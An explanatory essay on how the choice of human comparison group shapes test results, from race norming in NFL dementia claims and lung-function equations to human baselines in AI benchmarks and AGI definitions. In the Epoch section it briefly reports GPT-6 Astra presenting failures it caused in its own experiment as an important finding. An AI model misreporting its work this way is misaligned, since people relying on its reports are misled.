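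The first results came that August. WHYY's *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022) reports that the administrator had rescored the tests of 646 Black men, and nearly half now qualified for some benefit. Sixty-one, fewer than one in ten, had early to moderate dementia and qualified for cash awards averaging more than $600,000. Nearly 250 had milder dementia and would get up to $35,000 each in testing and treatment rather than cash.

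These 646 men were also the most likely to benefit, because they had met the program's other testing requirements and would have qualified if they had been White. Thousands of other Black players could ask for rescoring or a new test, but many had weaker cases, so the results can't show what share of all Black retirees had lost benefits because of race norms. Race norms also weren't the only obstacle. Dale reports that only three in ten dementia claims had led to payment by March 2022, and describes a widow whose claim would have failed even under the new scoring.

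Public accounts of the rescoring give little detail about the norms that replaced the old ones, such as whose scores they use or whether they still adjust for education. Good Morning America's *Neuropsychologists call for elimination of race-norming in clinical tests* reported in late 2021 that the NFL would pay a panel of experts to develop "diagnostically accurate, race neutral, long-term norms", and that they hoped to finish within a year of the new agreement taking effect.

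If all 646 men would have qualified under White norms, as WHYY reports, but fewer than half qualified after rescoring, then the new scoring must be stricter than the White norms, as one would expect if its norms were based on a racially mixed sample. Such norms would help Black players but make it slightly harder for White players to qualify than before. This inference is tentative because WHYY may have been describing the group loosely.

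Researchers have also scored retired players with several concussions both with and without race norms. More of the Black players counted as impaired without them, but this is nearly inevitable because removing race norms raises the score expected of Black players, so it can't show which norms were more accurate. More informatively, risk factors for heart disease predicted impairment in attention, processing speed, learning and memory under race-neutral norms, but predicted it less well under race norms. This fits the critics' concern that race norms can hide the effects of poor health. The players' history of concussions did not predict impairment under either set of norms, which is evidence against assuming that a low score in a former player must come from football.

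### The league's disability plans

Like the concussion settlement, the NFL's disability plans, which pay former players with cognitive impairments, used race norms. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-NFL Players Allege Race-Norming in League Disability Plan* (2023) describes a suit by Stacey Bailey and Eric Curry, who said that race norms had reduced their benefits from the moderate level to the mild one. The norms affected how much the plan paid, even to players it accepted as impaired.

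In June 2021 the plans told their doctors to stop adjusting for race, but Beasley Allen (2026), the players' law firm, points out that the plans did not rescore earlier decisions. Bloomberg Law's *NFL Benefit Plans Strike Deal Over Cognitive Test Race-Norming* (2026) reports that under a settlement proposed in May 2026, the plans would rescore non-White players' tests going back to 2012, using race-neutral methods the two sides negotiated. The plans deny wrongdoing, and nobody yet knows how many players would receive more money.

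Mealey's *‘Rescoring’ Settlement In NFL Benefits Lawsuit Wins Preliminary Approval* (2026) reports that a judge gave the deal preliminary approval on June 1. Players can object to the deal but can't opt out, and more than 100 had objected by September 30, according to Florio's *More than 100 former players object to settlement of class action* (2026).

### Lung function, payments and jobs

Cognitive tests have helped Black Americans in one setting and harmed them in another. With lung-function tests, a single change to the norms can both help and harm the same person. In these tests, a patient blows into a machine that measures how much air comes out and how fast. Doctors compare the result with what an equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. Older equations also included race, and generally predicted lower lung function for Black people than for White people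 of the same age, height and sex.

Suppose a Black man blows out 3.3 liters. An equation with race predicts 4.0 liters, so he has 83% of the predicted amount. An equation without race predicts 4.4 liters, so he has 75%. If a disability program pays people below 80% and an employer requires at least 80%, he qualifies for the job but not the payment under the first equation, and the reverse under the second. Removing race usually lowers the predicted result for a White man, so the change has the opposite effect for him.

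In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, Diao and colleagues estimated the size of these effects by comparing widely used race-based equations from 2012 with race-neutral ones from 2022. They projected that switching to the race-neutral equations would raise annual disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion and reduce payments to White veterans by about $0.5 billion. The switch could also change the eligibility of about 2.3 million Americans for certain jobs with lung-function requirements, such as firefighting. These projections depend on employers and agencies keeping their present cut-offs.

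The two sets of equations predicted symptoms, later disease and death about equally well, so accuracy is little reason to prefer either one, even though the choice affects large sums of money and many people's jobs. Employers could avoid part of the problem by testing the work itself, for example by having would-be firefighters climb stairs in full equipment. A program that compensates people for lost lung function cannot do this, because it has to estimate how well their lungs worked before the loss.

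## Who the humans are in AI benchmarks

Developers of a new AI benchmark rarely have existing norms to use, so they have to recruit people and test them to get a human baseline, often with far fewer people than a clinical test publisher would use. The choice of people can matter even more than the choice of equation in lung-function tests. In 2023, the same bar exam score placed OpenAI's GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile of one group of candidates and below the median of another.

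### How a human baseline is made

*TasteVal*, a test of how well AI systems design machine-learning experiments, illustrates the work involved in comparing them with people. Its developers, Jaffe and Sherburn, recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting. The researchers and the AI systems had the same limits of 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. A separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for both, so programming skill made little difference. The researchers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. An average human attempt cost $9,123, including pay at $119 an hour, while an attempt by the best AI system cost $282.

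Costs like these keep baselines small. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has at most a few human attempts at each of its software tasks and relies on estimates for tasks with none.

Pay also affects how hard people try. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has played down its data on how often people succeed, because the participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. If participants gave up on tasks they could have finished, counting those failures in the baseline would make AI systems look better than they are.

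Even with the same people, the choice of statistic can change how an AI system compares with them. Suppose five people score 40, 55, 60, 70 and 95 on a benchmark with a pass mark of 70, and an AI system scores 68. The system beats the mean (64), the median (60) and three of the five people, but it fails the test and scores far below the best person. Its lead over the mean is also doubtful, because with five scores this spread out, the standard error of the mean is about 9 points. Another five people from the same population could easily average more than 68.

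In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues used research on measurement and AI evaluation to build a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, then reviewed 115 baselines against it. They conclude that current methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI, even though developers often describe models as "super-human".

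A separate reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), sets out what developers should disclose when they test a model's chemical and biological capabilities. For a human baseline, they should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. They should also report any differences between the human and AI versions of the test, and justify any comparison of a model's average with a different human statistic, such as the best score. Developers with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

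These requests are modest, but developers have not met them consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard, which covers more than human baselines. All three reports included several of the recommended details, but coverage was uneven, and a few details appeared in none of them.

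### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Its 200 multiple-choice questions are worth up to 200 points in total, and its essays and practical writing tasks are worth up to another 200. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298. Most states that use the exam require 270 to pass.

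Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the source of GPT-4's reported percentile. OpenAI's technical report cited no source for it, and the organization that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The figure most likely came from a footnote in a draft paper by the team that ran the simulated exam. The footnote cited a percentile chart "from a recent exam administration" that put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam, and its February 2019 chart put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

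February candidates are a poor reference group because most of them are retaking the exam after failing in July. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 candidates in February 2021 were repeaters. The median score in the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so the median February candidate would fail in a state that requires 270.

Martínez then compared GPT-4 with other groups. The table gives its percentile in each:

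| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The July figures come from an Illinois chart, but there was no chart for first-time candidates or for those who passed. Martínez estimated their scores by assuming that they follow a bell curve. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to have about the same average, so the average total is about 287.6. To find the standard deviation, Martínez used the pass mark and the pass rate in New York, the state with the most candidates. If we know what share of people score below the pass mark, the bell curve gives the z-score of that mark, and then:

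Standard deviation = (pass mark − mean) / *z*

Martínez's percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's z-score is therefore (298 − 287.6) / 35, or about 0.3, which is near the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates.

Martínez removed every score below 270 to compare GPT-4 only with people who passed. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270 and 62% score below GPT-4, so about 31% passed with a lower score than GPT-4. They make up 31/69, or 45%, of those who passed. The paper's results section also gives the 45th percentile, but its abstract gives the 48th. Another of the paper's tables puts a score of 300 at the 48th percentile, so the abstract's figure may come from rounding or an earlier version of the analysis.

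The method depends on rough assumptions. It combines a national average with New York's pass rate, and New York's candidates may not be typical. For the two halves of the exam, it assumes that first-time candidates' scores vary as much as those of all July candidates. It also treats anyone who scored below 135 on one half as having failed the whole exam, although a strong score on the other half can make up for a weak one. Martínez acknowledges that this last assumption is implausible.

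But errors in these assumptions would probably matter less than the choice of group. If the standard deviation were 30 points, GPT-4 would be at the 64th percentile of first-time candidates and the 49th of those who passed. At 40 points, it would be at the 60th and the 41st, and all four figures are well below the 90th.

The essay score is also uncertain. Official graders train for the job, use a detailed scoring guide and practice on the same 30 essays to make sure they agree. Lawyers on the team that tested GPT-4 compared its essays with good answers published by Maryland, without knowing what scores those answers had received. At first they also knew which essays were GPT-4's. If they scored its essays 9 points too high, the essays would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th, but GPT-4 would still pass comfortably with a total of 289.

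The multiple-choice score held up better. Martínez ran the questions 50 times and got an average of 75.6% correct, almost the same as the original team's 75.7%. Changing the instructions made a bigger difference. With a bare request to answer the question, GPT-4 scored 70.9%, which would put it at the 64th percentile of first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half. With sample questions and worked answers added, it scored 79.5% and reached the 87th percentile. Human candidates can't choose their instructions. They also take the exam without books, while GPT-4 had learned from a huge body of text that may have served much the same purpose.

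The right comparison group depends on the claim. OpenAI's phrase "test takers" includes everyone who sits the exam, so the July figure of 68 is probably the fairest check on it. July is the main sitting, but it still includes repeaters, who may appear in the data several times. A comparison of GPT-4 with new lawyers should use only those who passed. However, membership in that group depends on the same score used to rank its members, so a candidate who scores exactly 270 ranks at the bottom despite scoring high enough to practice law. Zaman and colleagues' norms had a milder form of this problem because they left out healthy low scorers.

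Neither ranking shows how well GPT-4 would do a lawyer's job. The exam covers general law that differs from the law of any particular state, and answering multiple-choice questions isn't part of a lawyer's work. Candidates gain little by scoring far above the pass mark, so a high percentile may partly reflect how much a candidate chose to study. The claim that GPT-4 passed is more secure than any of the percentiles, because GPT-4 scored 28 points above the pass mark.

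The case is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models would almost certainly do much better. By *TasteVal*'s measure, the best model in October 2026 was about 85 times as efficient as GPT-4 at designing experiments.

### Comparison groups in current tests

Most prominent AI tests now use harder tasks and different kinds of people. The table shows who they are in five current tests, along with the best recent results:

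| Test | The humans | Human figure used | Best recent AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Contracted professionals with about five years' experience | Average time of those who succeed | Half of tasks that take people up to 27 hours |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers | One finished product per project | 41.3% of projects |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | Its own employees | The standard it expects of them | 82% of the standard, on average |
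| ARC-AGI-3 | People who tried the puzzles | Whether people could solve each one | 79%, or 100% with an adapted setup |
| *TasteVal* | 24 researchers, at least two per task | Best attempt at each task | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency |

"Human level" means something different in every row. In the first row it is a typical success, in the third it is a standard that some employees may not always meet, and in the last it is the best of a few experts.

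### Timed professionals

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long people take to do it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time. The curve has roughly this form:

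Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time people take to complete a task, and *b* determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them much faster. The model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

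*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

The people METR hires are skilled but start each task without prior context. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who would take longer than someone who already knew the project. So a time horizon of 27 hours supports the claim that a model can do about half of the self-contained software tasks that would take a capable newcomer 27 hours. It doesn't show that the model could do three days of an experienced employee's work, which may depend on knowledge of the project and conversations with colleagues. The figure also doesn't apply to other kinds of work. In an earlier comparison, time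 horizons for tasks that involve seeing and using a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

METR expects that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish tasks sooner than its contractors. If METR timed those engineers instead, every task would count as shorter, and every model's time horizon would shrink even though its performance had not changed. Timing slower people would lengthen the time horizons, just as a lower-scoring reference group makes a patient look healthier.

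METR averages people's completion times using the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very slow people. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours, while the ordinary mean is five. Using ordinary means would raise METR's estimates of task length by about 25% on average.

METR also leaves out failed human attempts, because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. It therefore compares models that need to succeed only half the time with people who always succeed. Leaving out failures also makes the tasks look shorter than they are. If someone gives up after ten hours, the task would probably have taken them longer than that, but METR doesn't count their attempt in its average.

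*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated how much these choices matter. Counting failed human attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. The error could be larger if METR's contractors were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals. If they differed from typical professionals by as much as individuals usually differ from one another, time horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The latest time horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

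The rate of growth is more reliable, because an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same amount cancels out when you compare one model with another. None of ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The main worry is that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the measured growth would be slower than the real growth.

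Longer tasks make all these problems harder to fix. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that it had only estimates of human times for most of its longer tasks. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. At the rate *TasteVal* paid, that would cost about $380,000 in wages, even if every attempt succeeded.

On some of METR's new tasks, which call for judgment, the results are quite different from those on software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon can't summarize both these results and the software results, so claims about "human-level" research need to specify the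 kind of task as well as the people used for comparison.

### Work that a client or employer would accept

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects from paid freelance work. Each includes a human professional's finished work, and evaluators judge by hand whether the AI system's version is at least as good. Scale AI, which helped create the test, reports that the best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% fell below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or unusable, with problems such as truncated videos and empty folders.

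Those results date from October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

People would not score 100% on this test either, so the model's score does not mean it is less than halfway to human level. Suppose a second group of equally skilled freelancers repeated every project. Evaluators who judged strictly by quality would rate the new work at least as good as the original only a little over half the time. The figure would be higher if they accepted anything a reasonable client would pay for. A typical freelancer's score is therefore probably between 50% and 100%, and finding the actual figure would require more freelancers to do the same projects.

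The result supports the claim that an AI system can complete about two in five projects like these to a professional standard. It is weak evidence of how the system ranks among freelancers, because one finished product per project doesn't show how much freelancers differ.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, compares models with the standard it sets for its own employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tests models on tasks including graphic design and planning research projects, and graders use the same criteria they would apply to a person's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task to the model. The leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

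Hong and colleagues treat 65% as a failure because Epoch would reject or revise each of these pieces of work if an employee submitted it. The easier criteria may also account for most of the score. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it tested. The experiment may have met many of the criteria even though its main conclusion was wrong.

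Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and no model met the employee standard on any task. But two Claude models matched a contractor's work in analyzing a data center. The same analysis could therefore count as human-level or below standard, depending on whether the comparison is with a contractor or an employee.

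No model met the standard on any task, also partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had already removed basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If it keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will always appear to fail at everything that remains. The test can still show an employer which parts of a job need a person, but it can't show what share of the job AI can do unless the completed tasks stay in the count.

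Epoch's standard is close to criterion-referenced, since the model's result doesn't depend on how many employees do better. This makes it useful for deciding whether to delegate a task at Epoch. The results may not apply to another organization, which might accept a cluttered graph that Epoch's designers would send back.

### Solvable puzzles and the best expert

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of interactive puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all the puzzles when the test launched in March 2026, and leading models scored under 1%. The human results ruled out impossible puzzles as the reason models failed, and so supported a strong claim that AI lacked some ability that people have.

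They were less informative about how a typical person would do. If half the people who tried each puzzle failed it, and it was a different half each time, people could solve every puzzle between them, but the average person would score only 50%. A model that scored 60% would be better than average, even though it would have failed puzzles that many people could solve.

Models improved within months. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The gap of almost 30 points shows how much the setup can affect a score, which is why examiners in a clinic all read from the same script. The perfect score shows that the model can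 solve these puzzles under favorable conditions, but not how far it is ahead of people, because 100% is the maximum.

Jaffe and Sherburn designed *TasteVal* so that models could far outperform the experts. They divide the compute that the best human attempt needed to reach a given score by the compute that the model needed to reach it. If an expert needs 40 hours on a chip and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is fairly good evidence that it beat the experts, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

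The best attempt is a demanding comparison. With 24 experts and eight tasks, each task had about three experts on average. If experts' results follow a bell curve, the best of three will typically be about 0.85 standard deviations above the average expert, or near the 80th percentile. With ten experts per task, the best would typically be near the 94th. Recruiting more experts can therefore make a model look worse, even if the added experts are no more skilled.

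Taking the best attempt at each task also creates a composite person who may perform better than any real person. Lezak's best-performance method similarly overstates a patient's ability. The composite's advantage makes the *TasteVal* result more impressive, because Opus 5.5 did better than the composite even though its own figure is an average over repeated attempts.

The result applies to the conditions the experts worked under. All eight tasks give quick, clear feedback, and the researcher doesn't have to choose which problem is worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had not tried the harder version and might have fallen just as far, so a fair comparison would need a new human baseline.

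The models' good results on these tasks also don't show much about originality. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. None contained a newly invented component, and neither did the human experts' submissions. Most of the human submissions and most of the more successful AI ones combined existing methods.

Human comparisons become less useful once a model beats everyone in the group. When a model passes the experts' best score in *TasteVal*, its result reflects how quickly it reached that score but not how far it went beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then multiply the result by Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts. Opus 5.5's figure of 2.3 depends on both comparisons, so part of its human baseline is another AI system.

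## Which population an AI should be compared with

The human comparison group in most AI benchmarks is whoever the developers could find and afford. A few researchers have instead started by asking which people AI systems should be compared with. Most of them want to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system that can do most of the mental work people can do. They have proposed comparing AI systems with adults who have a secondary education, with skilled or well-educated adults, or with everyone in the world. A benchmark can also use a fixed standard or the scores of other AI systems instead of a human comparison group.

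### Adults with a secondary education

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing AI systems on ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generating output such as speech, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions, and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight. A large, demographically representative sample of adults would take the same tests, and the system would get a percentile for each faculty, producing a profile much like a patient's set of T-scores.

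This proposal comes closest to clinical practice. A single group of real people would take every test, so a system's percentile for memory could be compared with its percentile for reasoning.

The sample would exclude anyone without at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues want to capture the full range of human ability, which is a reason to include everyone, but they also want to know how systems will perform in real situations. They argue that these situations require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only as adults and sharpen through formal education.

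That second reason concerns fitness for a task, for which schooling is only a rough proxy. Someone who left school at 15 and has run a shop for thirty years has handled plenty of real situations. The reason also applies to some faculties more than others. Knowledge of history or science, which the framework counts as memory, depends heavily on school, but recognizing a voice or noticing a sudden movement probably doesn't.

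In the United States the rule would make little difference. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) cites census figures showing that 9.0% of Americans aged 25 or over had less than a high-school diploma in 2022. Suppose a system scores exactly at the median of all American adults. Even if all of the excluded 9% scored below it, it would beat 41 of every 91 people who remain, which puts it at the 45th percentile.

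The rule could matter much more elsewhere. Suppose half of a country's adults lack an upper secondary education and score one standard deviation lower on average than the other half. A system that matches the average of the educated half is at the 50th percentile with the rule and at about the 67th without it, because it also beats 84% of the less educated half. The rule would exclude many of the older Nigerians whom Zaman and colleagues tested. Burnell and colleagues don't say which country or countries the sample should represent, and that choice could easily matter more than the education rule.

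One argument for the rule is that it makes the comparison harder for the AI system. A developer who wants to claim human-level performance has an incentive to choose a low-scoring group, and an education floor limits how low-scoring that group can be.

The way Burnell and colleagues interpret the finished profile is more of a problem. They say that a system below the median on one or more faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses", but nearly every person is below the median on at least one. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair of faculties correlated 0.5 and scores followed bell curves, only one person in 11 would be. Clinicians know this problem from long test batteries, on which most healthy people have at least one abnormal score.

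A system that beats the median on all ten scores is well beyond a typical adult, and a system that falls below it on one or two may be no more uneven than most people. Reporting how many people in the sample beat the median on all ten would make the profile much easier to interpret and would require no extra testing.

Burnell and colleagues would treat a score at the 99th percentile on every faculty as a sign that a system can match almost anyone in the sample, but they warn that no practical sample captures everything people can do. With 1,000 participants, the 99th percentile depends on the scores of about ten people.

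### Skilled adults

Most people can't write a computer program or translate Welsh, so a system that did either badly would still outrank nearly everyone in a general sample. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, an earlier Google DeepMind proposal by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), avoids this by comparing systems only with adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, would be compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

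A system's level on a task depends on its percentile among those people. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The lowest level for AI, "Emerging", instead means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

These levels are useful to someone who would otherwise hire a skilled person, but a model's level can depend on whom we choose to count as skilled. GPT-4's bar exam score was at about the 90th percentile of February candidates, the 68th of July candidates and the 45th of candidates who passed. All three groups have studied law, but GPT-4 would be rated Expert compared with the first, Competent compared with the second and neither compared with the third.

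Morris and colleagues don't follow their own rule when they rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert because its pictures were better than "most people are able to draw". Most people draw poorly, so the rule calls for a comparison with illustrators, and DALL-E 2 might well have ranked lower among them.

The rule also changes the comparison group from task to task. To count as "Competent AGI", a system must reach the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, which means matching the median programmer at programming, the median translator at translation and so on. Nobody can do all of that, so the standard, like the composite expert in *TasteVal*, combines the abilities of many people. This is reasonable for estimating how much paid work a system could take over, since employers also hire different people for different jobs, but it can mislead readers who take "competent"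 to mean an ordinary capable person.

Morris and colleagues do not propose a benchmark or settle what share of tasks a system must pass to reach a given level, though they expect that share to be very high but below 100%.

### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, try to avoid the composite. They define AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as that of "a well-educated adult", and say they don't mean the combined knowledge of all such adults. They take their ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI.

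Two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, scored 27% and 57%. GPT-5 earned all 10 points for mathematics and all 10 for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. A person with that profile would have severe amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% and still have this defect, so they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, praises Hendrycks and colleagues' definition for specifying its reference group precisely and using population norms. The praise for the reference group is too generous, although the definition does draw on a great deal of careful work on human testing. Hendrycks and colleagues use "well-educated" to mean someone who has mastered the abilities on their list, with or without a degree, so a researcher could find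 such people only by giving them the tests first. Ranking GPT-4 among candidates who had passed the bar exam raised the same problem.

The definition relies largely on fixed pass marks for general knowledge and for reading and writing. For example, a system must exceed 85% on a test of physical common sense and earn at least 4 out of 6 on essays from an American graduate admissions test. It also needs a 5, the top grade, on Advanced Placement (AP) exams in academic subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a 5 often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of test-takers or better. Those test-takers are mostly American high-school students who chose to study the subject, which makes them an odd group to represent well-educated adults.

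The pass marks are also harder to meet together than separately. Full marks for science, social science and history require proficiency in at least two subjects in each, so a system that demonstrates proficiency through AP exams needs top grades in six or more. Many graduates could get one or two of those grades, but very few could get six without months of revision, so the standard is closer to a composite than Hendrycks and colleagues intended.

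GPT-5's total of 57% is hard to interpret without human scores. The paper's summary of results lists GPT-4 and GPT-5 but no people. If actual graduates averaged 75%, GPT-5 would have been 18 points behind them, compared with 43 points behind a perfect score. Burnell and colleagues similarly say that existing attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Giving the tests to a few hundred graduates would largely fix this and show which pass marks are out of line with what well-educated people can do.

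### Everyone in the world

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes the world population as the single reference group for every test. Nobody has tested a representative sample of that population, so the paper uses language models to estimate how it would perform.

One approach starts with questions that large groups of people have already answered. Sources include the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds; the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), which tests children of about 10 and 14; and the International Cognitive Ability Resource (ICAR), a free set of reasoning tests taken mostly by students.

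For each question, a language model receives the wording, the correct answer, a description of the test-takers and the share who answered correctly. It then estimates the share of the world's population that would do so, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. For example, in one PISA question, students work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and the model starts from the 19% who got it right to estimate the worldwide share.

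A formula converts the estimated share, *p*, into a level of difficulty:

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

The base, *B*, is the number of times rarer success becomes with each extra level. If *B* is 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. Romero and colleagues found that 10 did not suit every ability. For knowledge they estimate a base of about 5.1, so a question that 1% can answer is at level

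log(100) / log(5.1) = 2.8

For comprehension, the base is only 1.6, so a question of the same rarity is at level 9.8. For volume, which reflects how long a task takes, the base is 32 and the level is 1.3. Levels for different abilities therefore can't be compared directly. Anyone comparing a system's abilities with each other has to convert the levels back into shares of people.

Romero and colleagues compare their choice of population to the choice of the meter as a unit of length. Once the scale exists, anyone can place students, experts or AI systems on it, so it matters little which population defined it. The idea is attractive because current human baselines differ so much. Romero and colleagues also raise the objection that the world's population includes babies and people with dementia, so matching it is easier than matching healthy, educated adults. A common scale answers this objection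 because a researcher could still report where healthy, educated adults fall on it.

The comparison with the meter holds only if the estimates are accurate. To check them, Romero and colleagues gave language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as older people or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which they already knew. The table compares five language models with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the full sample did exactly as well as the subgroup:

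| Test | Average error, language models | Average error, no adjustment | Correlation with true rates, language models | Correlation with true rates, no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3 to 4 points | 7 points | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TIMSS | 12 to 16 points | 13 points | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the language models cut the error roughly in half. On TIMSS, three of the five produced larger errors than making no adjustment, and all five were worse at identifying which questions were harder, as measured by correlation. The correlations are not strictly comparable, because the unadjusted figure is an average across countries, while the language models' figures appear to pool all the countries. Pooling could lower a correlation even if the estimates for each country were good. It shouldn't affect the average errors in the same way, but those also give little reason to prefer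 the language models.

An appendix breaks the TIMSS results down by country. In one cluster of countries, which includes the United States, England, Australia and Ireland, the language models' estimates correlated about 0.59 with the true rates. In the other, which includes Egypt, Morocco, Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea and Finland, the correlation was about 0.02, so the estimates were almost useless for ranking questions by difficulty. The average error was similar, at 13.8 points in the first cluster and 15.1 in the second.

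Romero and colleagues conclude that the method gets worse as cultural distance from the models' training data increases, and they take this as proof that it isn't "randomly brittle". The evidence is weaker than they claim, because they formed the clusters by sorting countries by how well the models did, which made some gap between clusters inevitable. Finland and Singapore also fit the explanation poorly, and Romero and colleagues suggest that the models misjudge the order in which those countries teach topics.

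If the claim about cultural distance is right, the method is less reliable for an estimate for the whole world, because most people live outside the countries where it worked best.

The validation also leaves out the hardest step, which is extrapolating from schoolchildren or students to all of humanity, including adults who never went to school. No data exist to check that step. The validation instead tests predictions of a full sample from one of its own subgroups, which is fairly easy because the subgroup's members are part of the full sample.

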